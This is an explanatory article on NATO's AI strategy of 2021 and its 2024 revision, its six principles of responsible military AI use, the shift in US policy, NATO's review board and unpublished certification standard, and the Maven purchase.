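# NATO's AI strategy, its six principles of responsible use, and the officials behind them

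## The 2021 strategy and its 2024 revision

NATO's artificial intelligence strategy is the common policy on the use of AI in defence of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Christie (2022), in *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence*, gives examples of military AI that range from organising logistics and classifying images to tracking and engaging hostile targets. Defence ministers agreed the first version of the strategy in October 2021. National leaders endorsed a revision in July 2024, by which time ChatGPT had made generative AI widely known. The best-known part of the strategy is a set of six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness and bias mitigation.

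### How NATO makes policy

Under NATO's 1949 treaty, an attack on one member, or Ally, counts as an attack on all. NATO's main political body is the North Atlantic Council, where every Ally has a seat and nobody votes. The Allies consult until they reach a decision they can all accept (NATO 2023), and every committee below the Council follows the same rule. The treaty does not mention this consensus rule. According to FOI (2024), the Swedish defence research agency, it is a set of practices that developed in the absence of a voting procedure, and it survived an attempt by some US senators to abolish it in 2003, after the Allies had disagreed over Iraq. Allies seldom have to state their agreement. Under the "silence procedure", which *To Protect the Pledge* describes, governments have a set time to raise concerns, and those that raise none are taken to consent.

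The 2021 AI strategy had to be acceptable to thirty governments, so it uses terms like "appropriate" and "as applicable" wherever firmer ones might have led a government to object.

Member governments make NATO's decisions. Civilian and military officials at its headquarters prepare the work of the Council and its committees, according to Finland Abroad, the website of Finland's diplomatic missions. The civilians form the International Staff. Christie, who worked with one of its teams, highlights two units that NATO created there in 2019: an Innovation Unit, to speed up the adoption of technology, and a Data Policy Unit, to work out how to treat data as a strategic resource.

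The strategy covers both the NATO Enterprise, meaning NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies, and the Allies' armed forces, but it has more force over the Enterprise. The Allies can instruct the Enterprise collectively, while their armed forces, which own nearly all the equipment, answer to national governments. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), a later plan to speed up procurement, acknowledges that capability development is "almost entirely carried out nationally". A promise that "NATO and Allies" will do something can therefore work as an order to an agency in Brussels but as little more than a shared intention for an Ally's army.

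The strategy is not a treaty or any other form of law, and no court enforces it. Any legal duties an Ally has when it uses AI in war come from other sources. NATO states in the public summary of the 2021 text that the six principles "do not affect or supersede existing obligations and commitments", national or international. An Ally that ignored the strategy would still lose some credibility with the others and might find it harder to operate alongside them.

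### From a list of technologies to a strategy

AI came onto NATO's agenda in December 2019, when the leaders agreed a roadmap for seven technologies that NATO calls emerging and disruptive: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. According to the chronology in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, set up an advisory group of 12 outside experts from companies and universities in July 2020. The group's first annual report, in March 2021, made four recommendations for bringing in technology but none on responsible use. They were to raise technological literacy inside NATO, build a network of innovation centres, find new ways of financing innovation with the private sector, and form partnerships with outsiders.

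In February 2021, a month before that report came out, defence ministers endorsed an overarching strategy titled "Foster and Protect". It aimed to foster the development and adoption of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, and to guard against hostile use of these technologies and rivals' interference with the Allies' own. The AI strategy kept both aims and added an ethical one.

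The ministers agreed to the strategy on 21 October 2021, together with NATO's first policy on exploiting data. At the time, NATO (2021) announced that every priority area would get its own strategy, based on the same ethical approach. These have come slowly, with a quantum strategy in November 2023 and one for biotechnology in April 2024. Ministers also changed the list of priority areas. They added materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion, in 2022, then added communication networks and dropped data in 2023, leaving the current nine.

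NATO released only a summary of the strategy its ministers agreed to in 2021, as Kaushik (2021) noted a month later in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It did the same with the 2024 revision. On the day of that release, Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the full document was not out and that the summary contained few details. Neither full text appears to have been published since. Readers can therefore compare only the two summaries, and a sentence missing from the 2024 summary may still be in the unpublished full text.

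### The four aims of 2021

In NATO's summary the Allies set themselves four aims:

- to lead by example and encourage the responsible development and use of AI in defence;
- to speed up the adoption of AI and make it a normal part of how they develop capabilities, with systems that work together across the Alliance;
- to protect and monitor their AI technologies and their ability to innovate;
- to identify and guard against "malicious use of AI by state and non-state actors".

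Responsibility comes first in the list of aims, and the summary places the six principles "at the forefront" of the strategy. But putting those principles into practice appears under the third aim, as an example of a "security policy consideration", next to the protection of technology. Kaushik reasonably asked why it was placed there. One possible answer is that a system is also a security problem if the side using it cannot understand it or switch it off.

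The second aim explains why an alliance would want a common AI policy. Interoperability, the ability of one country's forces to use another's systems and services, is an old NATO concern, and Christie argues that AI makes it harder. Countries that buy a fighter aircraft or a warship have years to agree on requirements, but a small team can write a machine-learning tool for one headquarters in weeks, releasing rough versions and improving them as it goes. Sending every such tool through NATO's committees would eliminate that speed, while sending none would leave the Allies with many incompatible solutions to the same problem. Christie saw many good prototypes in defence ministries, but they were very hard to spread, even within one institution. He places the principles in this context too, saying that NATO wanted a consensus on a few essentials, built on commitments that individual countries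 were already making.

Much of the rest of the summary describes intentions. Allies and NATO would hold regular high-level talks with technology companies. They "should" develop security certification for AI, including audits to stress-test it, and national test centres "could" support the effort. The summary is firmer that NATO will conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI capabilities, but the Allies did not extend this promise to their own deployments.

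### What changed in 2024

Finland and Sweden had joined NATO by the Washington summit in July 2024, so 32 governments backed the revision. Heads of state and government endorsed it, whereas defence ministers had endorsed the original. The revision kept the four aims with small edits. The Allies had originally promised "proposals for AI Use Cases, new structures, and new programmes", and now promised to deliver use cases. The third aim gained a phrase about managing risks.

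The new element is generative AI, which produces text, code, images and sound. In NATO's revised summary, the Allies call it "vital" that NATO use such tools "as soon as possible" wherever they apply, but don't explain for what purposes. The tone is relatively optimistic, as Breaking Defense found, but the Allies also list concerns. These are a possible shortage of good public training data, the energy that large models consume, the question of who is accountable when people and machines work as a team, and the problems that can arise when armed forces adopt civilian products. They also call the safety concerns "significant, particularly for military use". The remedy they propose there is for NATO to influence international norms, and they put no limit on NATO's own use.

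The heart of the revision is a list of nine desired outcomes. In shortened form they are:

1. more AI use cases for the NATO Enterprise, in keeping with the six principles;
2. measurable steps to bring AI into Allied capabilities, through commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process;
3. a workforce across the Alliance that is ready for AI;
4. standards, assessment templates, review processes and other tools for responsible adoption;
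5. a better understanding of AI, including its use by potential adversaries;
6. the key elements of an Alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system works as intended and meets its requirements;
7. growing interoperability between all AI systems in the Alliance;
8. a larger part in shaping international norms and standards;
9. measures to deal with the convergence of AI and other new technologies.

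The Allies write that this list updates "six Outcomes" from the 2021 strategy, in light of progress made, and adds new ones. The 2021 summary contains no list of outcomes, so an outsider cannot tell which of the nine are new, whether the Allies dropped any of the old ones, or how much progress they had made on the rest. This gap is awkward because the Allies wanted "measurable steps".

Those measurable steps may still be the most consequential item. NATO uses its Defence Planning Process to set capability targets and assign them to individual Allies. The process is the closest thing NATO has to control over national forces, so tying AI to it goes beyond stating shared good intentions. How far beyond depends on what the targets contain, and the public text gives no figure, date or unit of measurement.

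The 2024 revision also made firmer commitments on testing. Breaking Defense noted that in 2021 national test centres "could" support NATO's ambition, while the 2024 outcome "will" use the test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups. The Allies also want their test facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application meets the six principles. Yet nearly three years after ministers had committed themselves to testing and assurance, the Allies conceded in the same 2024 summary that NATO still "needs to strengthen its understanding" of which services, skilled testers and certification bodies exist and how mature they are.

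NATO (2024) announced that the revision identified AI-enabled disinformation, information operations and gender-based violence as issues "for the first time". The 2021 summary had mentioned disinformation, but the Allies' concern then was that hostile actors would use it to spread distrust of military AI. By 2024 they feared that people would use AI to create disinformation, which might sway elections, divide societies and demoralise troops. They also added the "weaponization of gendered narratives" and gender-based violence by technological means to their concerns. The 2024 summary describes little that NATO would do in response beyond foresight work and scenario planning.

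A smaller edit changed "malicious use of AI by state and non-state actors" to "adversarial use of AI" in the fourth aim. NATO gave no public reason. The old phrase could cover anyone's conduct, and Kaushik had asked in 2021 whether an Ally could count as a malicious state actor, pointing to Turkey's use of drones in Libya. The new phrase is most naturally read as covering only use by adversaries, so that question no longer arises. But the change may simply bring the wording closer to the rest of NATO's vocabulary.

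The Allies name all six principles in the public summary of the revised strategy, without repeating or changing their definitions. They also stress the need to follow them, at one point urging NATO to "accelerate the responsible adoption of AI capabilities in a responsible manner". The 2021 promise of risk or impact assessments before deployment does not reappear in the same words. The closest equivalents are the assessment templates and review processes in the fourth outcome, which NATO hopes to have but does not commit to using before a system goes into service. The 2021 promise presumably still stands, since the revision builds on the earlier strategy and NATO presents the two together.

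### Faster adoption, 2025 and 2026

Later documents focus on speed. At their summit in The Hague on 25 June 2025, Allied leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which covers all kinds of new technological products. The goal is to take no more than 24 months, "in general", from identifying a need to acquiring a product and bringing it into the armed forces. NATO allots about three months of that to market research and twelve to testing and integration combined, counted from when an Ally has found a candidate product. A footnote allows the timetable to vary with the product's maturity and nature. Each Ally is responsible for carrying out the plan.

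NATO Innovation Ranges and NATO Innovation Badges support the plan. The Ranges are standing sites where forces can test products in realistic conditions. The one in Latvia, for uncrewed systems, began its first TEVV campaign in March 2026. The Badges are meant to mark products that have passed tests and security vetting, so that one Ally can trust what another has tested. The public text does not list conformity with the six principles among the things a badge certifies.

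Allies also agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks", which mainly means the risk of paying for things that turn out not to work. On its face, this does not permit fielding unsafe systems, and the same paragraph requires adoption to follow international law and the Principles of Responsible Use. But a review before deployment is also a procedure, so accepting procedural risk could affect it, and twelve months is a short time to test and integrate a system whose behaviour is hard to predict. The plan gives Allies more places to test systems but less time to test them. For AI, the effect on the principles will depend on which of these changes matters more in practice.

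A year later, at the Ankara summit of July 2026, the leaders turned to production. The Innovation Scale-Up Package (NATO, 2026) has three parts. The Allies issued a public statement of what they need in five areas, including air and missile defence, deep strike and medical evacuation. They called on banks, pension funds and other private investors to put significantly more capital into defence technology over three years. They also set up the NATO Engine, a network through which young companies without factories can rent spare capacity from manufacturers, with NATO's procurement agency running the pilot. The package mentions neither AI nor the principles, which is unsurprising in a paper about factories and finance. But NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, the leaders' main statement, also omits responsible use and gives AI only half a sentence, which says the Allies are developing a shared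 "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration is only a page long and repeals nothing, but it does show which subjects the leaders prioritised.

None of this has replaced the strategy. NATO still presents the 2021 and 2024 texts together as its AI strategy, on a page updated on 30 November 2026. Its newest technology strategy, released on 18 November (NATO, 2026), deals with communication networks. The AI page reorders the four aims, putting accelerating adoption first and responsible use second, and replaces the aim of protecting the Allies' own technology with that of supporting "innovative AI capabilities". Because a web page is not a Council decision, these changes are evidence only of emphasis at headquarters.

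Rewriting the strategy itself would now be difficult. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, argues that agreement on AI depended on American leadership, and that Washington has since "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". Any change needs the agreement of all 32 Allies, so the United States could block any tightening of the principles, and any European Ally could block their removal. The 2024 text can therefore stay in force for a long time.

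## What the six principles ask, and whether they bind

The definitions of the six principles date from 2021 and fill about half a page. In the public summary of that year's strategy, NATO and the Allies commit to ensuring that the AI applications "they develop and ..." follow all six "at the various stages of their lifecycles". The commitment therefore covers software that an army buys as well as software it writes, and it starts at the design stage. It applies to every type of AI application, from tools that schedule aircraft repairs to those that guide missiles.

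Much of the wording of NATO's principles comes from the United States. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, had recommended them the year before in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. Two months before NATO's strategy came out, Stanley-Lockman (2021) found in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* that the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical principles for defence. Officials from "close partner nations" had also taken part in the American consultations. According to Christie, whom the Aspen Institute lists as the lead consultant on NATO's strategy, the American commitments were the furthest along of the national commitments NATO meant to build on. NATO kept all five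 principles, renamed "equitable" as bias mitigation, and added lawfulness at the top of the list.

### The wording of each principle

Lawfulness means that Allies follow national and international law when they develop and use AI. NATO specifically names human rights law and international humanitarian law, "as applicable". International humanitarian law is the law of war, which forbids, among other things, attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The American list has no lawfulness principle because the department treated existing law as the foundation for its principles. NATO had to accommodate thirty legal systems, and governments probably found it easy to agree to obey the law. Stanley-Lockman found that legal compliance was one of the points on which allied views already converged.

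The phrase "as applicable" leaves each Ally's existing legal duties unchanged, and those duties differ. Every European Ally is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, while the United States and Canada are not. Governments also disagree about how far human rights law governs what soldiers do in battle.

Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, Allies are to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". NATO took the first phrase from the American text. The Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* assigns the duty of judgment and care to the department's own personnel. NATO's sentence doesn't specify who is responsible, so it could be a programmer, a commander or a minister. The word "appropriate" sensibly allows an army to take more care over a targeting tool than over a scheduling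 tool, but it sets no minimum for either. The principle also doesn't require a person to approve each action the system takes.

NATO's third principle, explainability and traceability, goes further than its American counterpart in its title but arguably less far in its text. A system is traceable if someone can follow an output back to the data and design choices behind it. It is explainable if someone can also give a meaningful reason why those inputs led to that output, which is much harder with a large neural network. The American principle covers only traceability, but it specifies who must understand the system ("relevant personnel") and includes "transparent and auditable" methods and data sources. NATO asks for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", without specifying to whom, and leaves out "auditable", though it adds checks by NATO or national bodies.

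It is hard to decide how much explanation is appropriate, because the most accurate model is often one that nobody can explain. The text allows either that model or a clearer but less accurate one. The more accurate model may mistake fewer civilian lorries for military ones, so rejecting it could lead to more deaths. But if investigators cannot tell why a system made a mistake, they will struggle to assign responsibility or prevent a repeat.

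Reliability is the easiest principle to inspect. Each application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and developers and users must test its safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life cycle, so an inspector can ask to see the written use case and the test results. NATO refers to "robustness" where the American text, available in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), refers to effectiveness. The word suits the strategy's concern elsewhere with manipulation and sabotage. NATO also added certification but did not say what a certificate must cover.

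Governability requires that a system allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", that it be possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can intervene when the system behaves in unintended ways. The Americans required the ability to disengage or deactivate such a system. NATO requires the ability to "take steps, such as" disengagement or deactivation, which makes an off switch an example rather than a requirement. A system that does something terrible exactly as its designers intended would satisfy this principle, and only the principle of lawfulness could rule it out.

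Under the last principle, bias mitigation, allies promise only to take "proactive steps" to minimise "any unintended bias" in AI applications and data sets. The principle is limited to unintended bias because some bias is necessary. A system that finds tanks, for example, has to be biased towards tanks. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO explains that it means biases against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. The American text also promised only steps against unintended bias, so NATO's title describes the commitment more accurately than the American term "equitable" did.

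### An invented example

Suppose that an Ally's army buys a tool that scans drone video and flags military vehicles for an analyst. The example is invented, but the use is not far-fetched. When the Associated Press, in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), reported on the American principles, it chose systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as its illustration. A reasonable reading of NATO's text would have the two sides do roughly this:

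| Principle | The developer | The analyst and commander |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Has lawyers review the intended use and the training data | Treat a flag as a lead, and establish separately that a vehicle is a lawful target |
| Responsibility and accountability | Records who approved each version | Name the officer who answers for acting on a flag |
| Explainability and traceability | Logs the image, model version and confidence score behind each flag | Learn to read the display, and keep the logs for investigators |
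| Reliability | States the terrain, weather and altitude the tool can handle, and measures its errors there | Keep it out of snow or fog until someone has tested it there |
| Governability | Builds in a warning for unfamiliar imagery and a way to switch off | Overrule doubtful flags, and stop using the tool if it misbehaves |
| Bias mitigation | Checks whether the tool mistakes one region's farm lorries for army ones | Look for vehicles it missed, and watch for their own habit of trusting it |

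Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, sketch a similar system for a submarine's periscope. In their example, the software detects a fishing boat but cannot determine whether it is military or civilian, so it alerts the user that it needs help. A heat map then shows which parts of the image drove the result. The boat's harpoon had pushed the result towards "military", which a person can see at once is a mistake. The researchers, who work for the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, insist that a human remain the final and sole decision-maker. However, the paper describes a screen design, so it doesn't show how well a tired crew with minutes to decide would read a heat map.

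The principles become harder to reconcile when the tool improves. Suppose the supplier replaces its vehicle detector with a general-purpose model that can also describe what a convoy seems to be doing and answer the analyst's other questions. No test can cover every question an analyst might ask. The army could define the use case as flagging vehicles, test that, and block everything else. This would satisfy the reliability principle but remove most of what made the new model attractive. Or the army could define the use case as "supporting imagery analysts", which is so broad that it would barely count as "well-defined".

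In the 2024 revision, NATO distinguished narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from "multi-purpose" frontier and foundation models, and noted that their risks differ. It did not say how the reliability principle should apply to multi-purpose models.

More testing would not remove the problem entirely. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who has written principles for British military AI, told the UK Parliament that unpredictability is "intrinsic to the technology itself". If she is right, governability matters more, because users will encounter behaviour that no test revealed. But an analyst can only overrule a flag that looks wrong, and few flags will look wrong when the model is usually right and its output rarely includes reasons.

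### How far the principles bind

"Commit" is the strongest verb in the text. TechInformed's *NATO future conflicts may be won or lost by AI* quotes the NATO official Nikos Loutas calling the principles "a true commitment". In the summary, however, the Allies set up no inspector, duty to report or penalty, so each government judges for itself whether it complies. The Allies call the principles "a baseline for Allies" and note that some members already have national principles, which the NATO text does not override.

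The principles also don't mention autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. This may be because NATO borrowed from the US Department of Defense, which had issued a separate directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, in 2012. Stanley-Lockman points out that this directive let the department keep autonomy in weapons separate from its AI principles. NATO had no such directive when it took over the principles.

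NATO filled part of the gap a year later. In its October 2022 plan for autonomous systems, it stated that the six principles apply to systems that use AI. It also promised to align with guiding principles that states had endorsed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss such arms. Those guiding principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Neither the plan nor the principles rule out any particular weapon.

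There is a good case for such loose wording, because NATO decides by consensus and its members might not have agreed to a stricter text. Stanley-Lockman's case for shared principles is mainly practical. She argues that forces may be unable to work together if coalition partners think each other's systems rest on different legal and ethical assumptions. And if some countries set a higher bar for the AI they contribute to an operation, others may feel they are carrying more of the risk to life. She wanted a baseline that left each country room to interpret and rank the principles, and NATO adopted one.

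In *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, Dear and Pacholska go further and would have no new guiding principles. They argue that existing humanitarian law is neutral about technology and already holds people accountable when they delegate force to machines. On that view, vague principles do little harm. However, their argument is about narrow AI, and the reliability principle is hardest to apply to general-purpose models.

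The practical case has a weakness, because interoperability depends on Allies meaning roughly the same thing by "appropriate". If one army's appropriate testing takes a year and another's takes a week, the first will not trust the second's software just because both endorsed the same sentence. New treaty law is not filling the gap either. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence, as the Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, has noted, although humanitarian and human rights law still apply. The campaigner Verity Coyle told the UK Parliament that states should negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, including non-lethal ones. She said a swarm that only immobilises people and automates surveillance could still be highly oppressive.

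Legislators from the Allies' parliaments have taken a position between these two. In 2024 the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings them together but is separate from NATO and cannot instruct it, adopted Resolution 495 on the responsible military use of AI. In it they reaffirmed both the six principles and the need for a convention on lethal autonomous weapons, so they evidently did not think the principles made a convention unnecessary.

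The principles may have more force where funding depends on them. The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund that some of the Allies finance, reproduces them in an appendix to its responsible investment strategy (NIF (2026)). An investor can refuse to fund a company, but the AI strategy gives Allies no similar power over one another.

### The change in Washington

The principles have faced their hardest test so far from the United States, which supplied most of their wording. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* noted that the plan called for "secure and reliable" systems without defining either word, while a European white paper on defence AI cited NATO's principles. In its critical brief of November 2026, ICDS recalled that Europeans had assumed that American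 policy would stay within the consensus and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the agreed principles.

ICDS cites two quite different American documents. The blunter is the AI strategy of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. In it the Secretary of War tells his commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists testing, certification, and slow contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. That would leave less than a month to retest each new model on every defined use of the drone-imagery tool.

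The strategy's passage on "Responsible AI", under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", uses the term to mean models without "ideological 'tuning'" and contracts that permit "any lawful use". Under these contracts, the only limit a supplier may set on use is lawfulness, which is just one of the six requirements in NATO's list. The secretary neither names nor repeals the five principles of 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* now carries a "historical collection" banner, which is not a repeal. But the secretary ordered all existing AI guidance to be brought into line with his strategy, and because the principles are department policy, the new board could presumably waive procedures that rest on them.

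President Trump kept much more of the old vocabulary in the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law, and it requires agencies to test them rigorously. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to NATO's principle of governability. It also defines reliability, which the 2025 plan did not, and orders standardised testing methods within 120 days. The two sides of the Atlantic remain fairly close on these points, and closer than the ICDS account suggests.

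Other parts of NATO's list are missing from the memorandum or changed. It does not mention explainability or, by name, international humanitarian law, though "applicable laws" ought to include the latter. Commanders stay accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, surveillance and the privacy of Americans. The only reference to civilians in war is a hope that AI will help to "minimize harm" to them. Bias now means "ideological bias", whereas NATO's concern is with gender and ethnicity. Trump also rescinded the previous national security memorandum on AI and gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews to follow. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) still promises "responsible use", but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, dismissed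 the language on civil liberties as "lip service".

The administration argues for speed on the grounds that rivals are already fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that earlier American rules slowed adoption and left the forces dependent on single vendors. Commercial models also improve so quickly that a military using last year's version loses part of its lead. Giving soldiers tools early produces feedback within days, which may expose faults that a laboratory would miss, and more capable systems might strike more precisely. The point about obsolescence is strong, because certifying a model is no help once it has fallen out of use. The claim about relative risk is weaker, because it depends on how often hurried testing misses a dangerous fault, and the department offers no estimate. ICDS also wants Europeans to adopt military AI faster, but it objects to treating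 speed as an end in itself.

None of this formally breaches anything the United States agreed to at NATO. An Ally that thinks another has abandoned the principles can do little beyond raising the matter in the usual committees. A European army that wants explainable American software or auditable test records will have to write those requirements into the contract and check the product itself.

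## How the principles are meant to be applied: the review board and DIANA

NATO defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board on 13 October 2022, a year after they agreed the strategy, to turn the six principles into practice. NATO (2022) announced that the board would govern the responsible development and use of AI and data across the NATO Enterprise, and that its first task would be to write a certification standard. The board works through standards and questionnaires. For physical testing, NATO looks to the laboratories linked to DIANA, its accelerator for start-ups.

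### The review board's mandate

NATO has published the board's terms only in outline, in its *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022). Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society and may be an expert in anything from computer science to philosophy. When the board first met, it included lawyers, engineers, soldiers and ethicists, along with NATO's own experts and nominees from Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the Alliance.

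Ministers gave the board three aims: to build trust among the public, innovators and the troops who use AI; to guide adoption by translating the principles into standards and good practice; and to be a forum where Allies and NATO staff exchange information. They also required that the board's output not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". This condition has a sensible purpose, since a questionnaire protects nobody if it is so long that project teams skip it. But any useful check will sometimes delay a project, and the summary does not specify who decides whether a delay was necessary. If the board works by consensus, as NATO's committees do, a single sceptical nominee could hold up a demanding rule.

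The board mainly produces toolkits for responsible AI for the NATO Enterprise. It also shares what it learns with the Allies, who may choose whether to use the toolkits or the lessons. Despite the board's name, the public summary of its terms gives it no power to review or stop an individual system. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has described the board as providing guidance, setting limits and helping Allies exchange information, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. Based on the summary, the board could set limits only through the standards it writes, though the full terms may give it more power.

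### One project's path through the process

Suppose a team at a NATO agency builds a tool to find ships in satellite images. NATO was already piloting AI for imagery analysis when it founded the board. The team would start with the board's toolkit. The project owner would then fill in a self-assessment of how well the tool follows the six principles and repeat it "periodically". Once the certification standard existed, "NATO Enterprise stakeholders" would ensure that the tool complied with it.

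The self-assessment is the weak point, because the person who judges whether the tool is reliable runs a project that will be late if the answer is no. The public summary doesn't name anyone outside the project who reads the answers, or specify an interval between assessments, a pass mark or a consequence for a bad result. The certification stage might provide an outside check, but "stakeholders" could mean the project's own managers. If an Ally's navy later adopts the tool, it can ask to see the assessment, redo it or ignore it.

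Self-assessment still has some value. A good list of questions will catch some of the things a team overlooks, and written answers give investigators something to compare with what happened. Self-assessment works worst when a team is under pressure to deliver or sincerely wrong about its own system, which is when a second reader would be most useful.

An American toolkit gives some idea of what the questions might be. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* (2024), Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said that his office and NATO had together developed a version that matched the American toolkit to NATO's principles. He added that NATO's version was not public. The American toolkit is public, and Tradewind AI, the website that hosts it, describes it as "a self-evaluation resource". The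 site now refers to the ethical principles of the "DoW", so someone has updated it since the Department of Defense became the Department of War.

*The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) explains how the original toolkit works. A team goes through six groups of activities in order, looking for anything that could go wrong. It records each problem as a "statement of concern" and tracks it for as long as the system is in use. The toolkit points the team to more than 70 tools and guides that may help. It also marks some questions as "gates", which the team should consider before moving to the next phase, such as from development to deployment. The gates are only recommendations, so a team can move on with concerns unresolved.

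The toolkit also requires the team to record who does each task, who must be consulted beforehand and who gives final approval. The roles include a specialist in AI ethics and risk, a legal or policy expert and a test specialist, which is a modest safeguard against one manager filling in the form alone. In 2024 the department was still developing a dashboard to let senior officials follow risks across many programmes. It is not publicly known whether NATO's version has any of these features.

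Johnson hoped aligned processes would save work, because a country might not have to put a model through its own process if another had already certified it. This is probably the best argument for a common procedure, but it depends on countries trusting each other's answers, which is hard when those answers come from the project team.

Allies can choose to be open about this kind of work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the ministry's governance, risk management and training for AI, and the ministry presents the report as part of a commitment to transparency.

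### The missing certification standard

The certification standard was supposed to strengthen these measures. Ministers wanted a process standard, which sets out how people should do the work. For the ship-finding tool, a process standard might require the team to test in bad weather and record the results, whereas a product standard might require the tool to find 95% of ships. A process standard can cover very different systems, from a scheduling tool to one that proposes targets, but a team can follow every step and still end up with a poor system.

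The board began writing the standard at its first meeting, on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) announced that the standard would include quality controls, cover data projects as well as AI, and be ready by the end of that year. It would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability, which are the principles that engineers can most easily check. In October 2022 the standard had been meant for the Enterprise's own projects, but NATO now intended it to help "industries and institutions across the Alliance" as well.

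On 28 November 2023, David van Weel, then the responsible Assistant Secretary General, told reporters that he still expected the standard by the year-end deadline, C4ISRNET reported. NATO's later accounts do not mention any announcement of the standard by that deadline. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a public talk by a NATO adviser in May 2024, included a slide of policy milestones that lists the board's founding under 2022 but no standard under 2023 or 2024. That July, Allied leaders listed standards and assessment templates among their desired outcomes, which suggests that they did not think they had enough of them.

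NATO also keeps a timeline of its technology policy, last updated on 30 November 2026, which lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion. The timeline includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal and a pilot product catalogue, so it would probably include a finished standard.

No certification standard, toolkit or assessment template from the board appears to be public, almost three years after the deadline. They may have been finished but not published, as happened with the toolkit that NATO developed with the Pentagon. It is also possible that the nominees could not agree, or that generative AI overtook their work, since ChatGPT came out only about two months before they began. NATO has not publicly explained the delay.

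Project owners inside NATO could follow an unpublished standard, but it would do little for the other people NATO had in mind in 2023. Start-ups could not design products to meet a standard they had not seen, and the public would have no reason to trust a check whose contents were secret.

### The Maven purchase

NATO's largest public test of its own rules so far is its purchase of the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the Alliance's technology, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025. The customer was Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. Because the Enterprise bought the system, the duty of self-assessment should apply in full.

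Maven connects command systems that previously could not share data, including old and custom-built ones, and applies AI to their data. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), its uses include targeting, planning, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions, and its AI includes large language models. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO exercises, called Maven the Alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

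NATO took six months to go from outlining what it needed to buying the system. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that "insane by defence standards". The analyst explained that software typically takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is usually out of date by then.

NATO bought Maven quickly, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was careless, since Maven was an existing product. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) quotes a SHAPE representative as saying it was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. This is decent evidence that the software works and that soldiers find it useful, but weaker evidence that it meets the principles, because an AI tool that performs well on one army's data may do worse on another's. NATO also bought Maven without a competition, so it had no rival bids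 to compare on, for example, explainability or the quality of their test records.

Soon after the purchase, NATO held its 2025 interoperability exercise, where it tries out systems from many countries together. It planned to demonstrate Maven there, but an official told Rozouvan that, for technical reasons, Maven would not be formally tested. The official hoped for more involvement in 2026.

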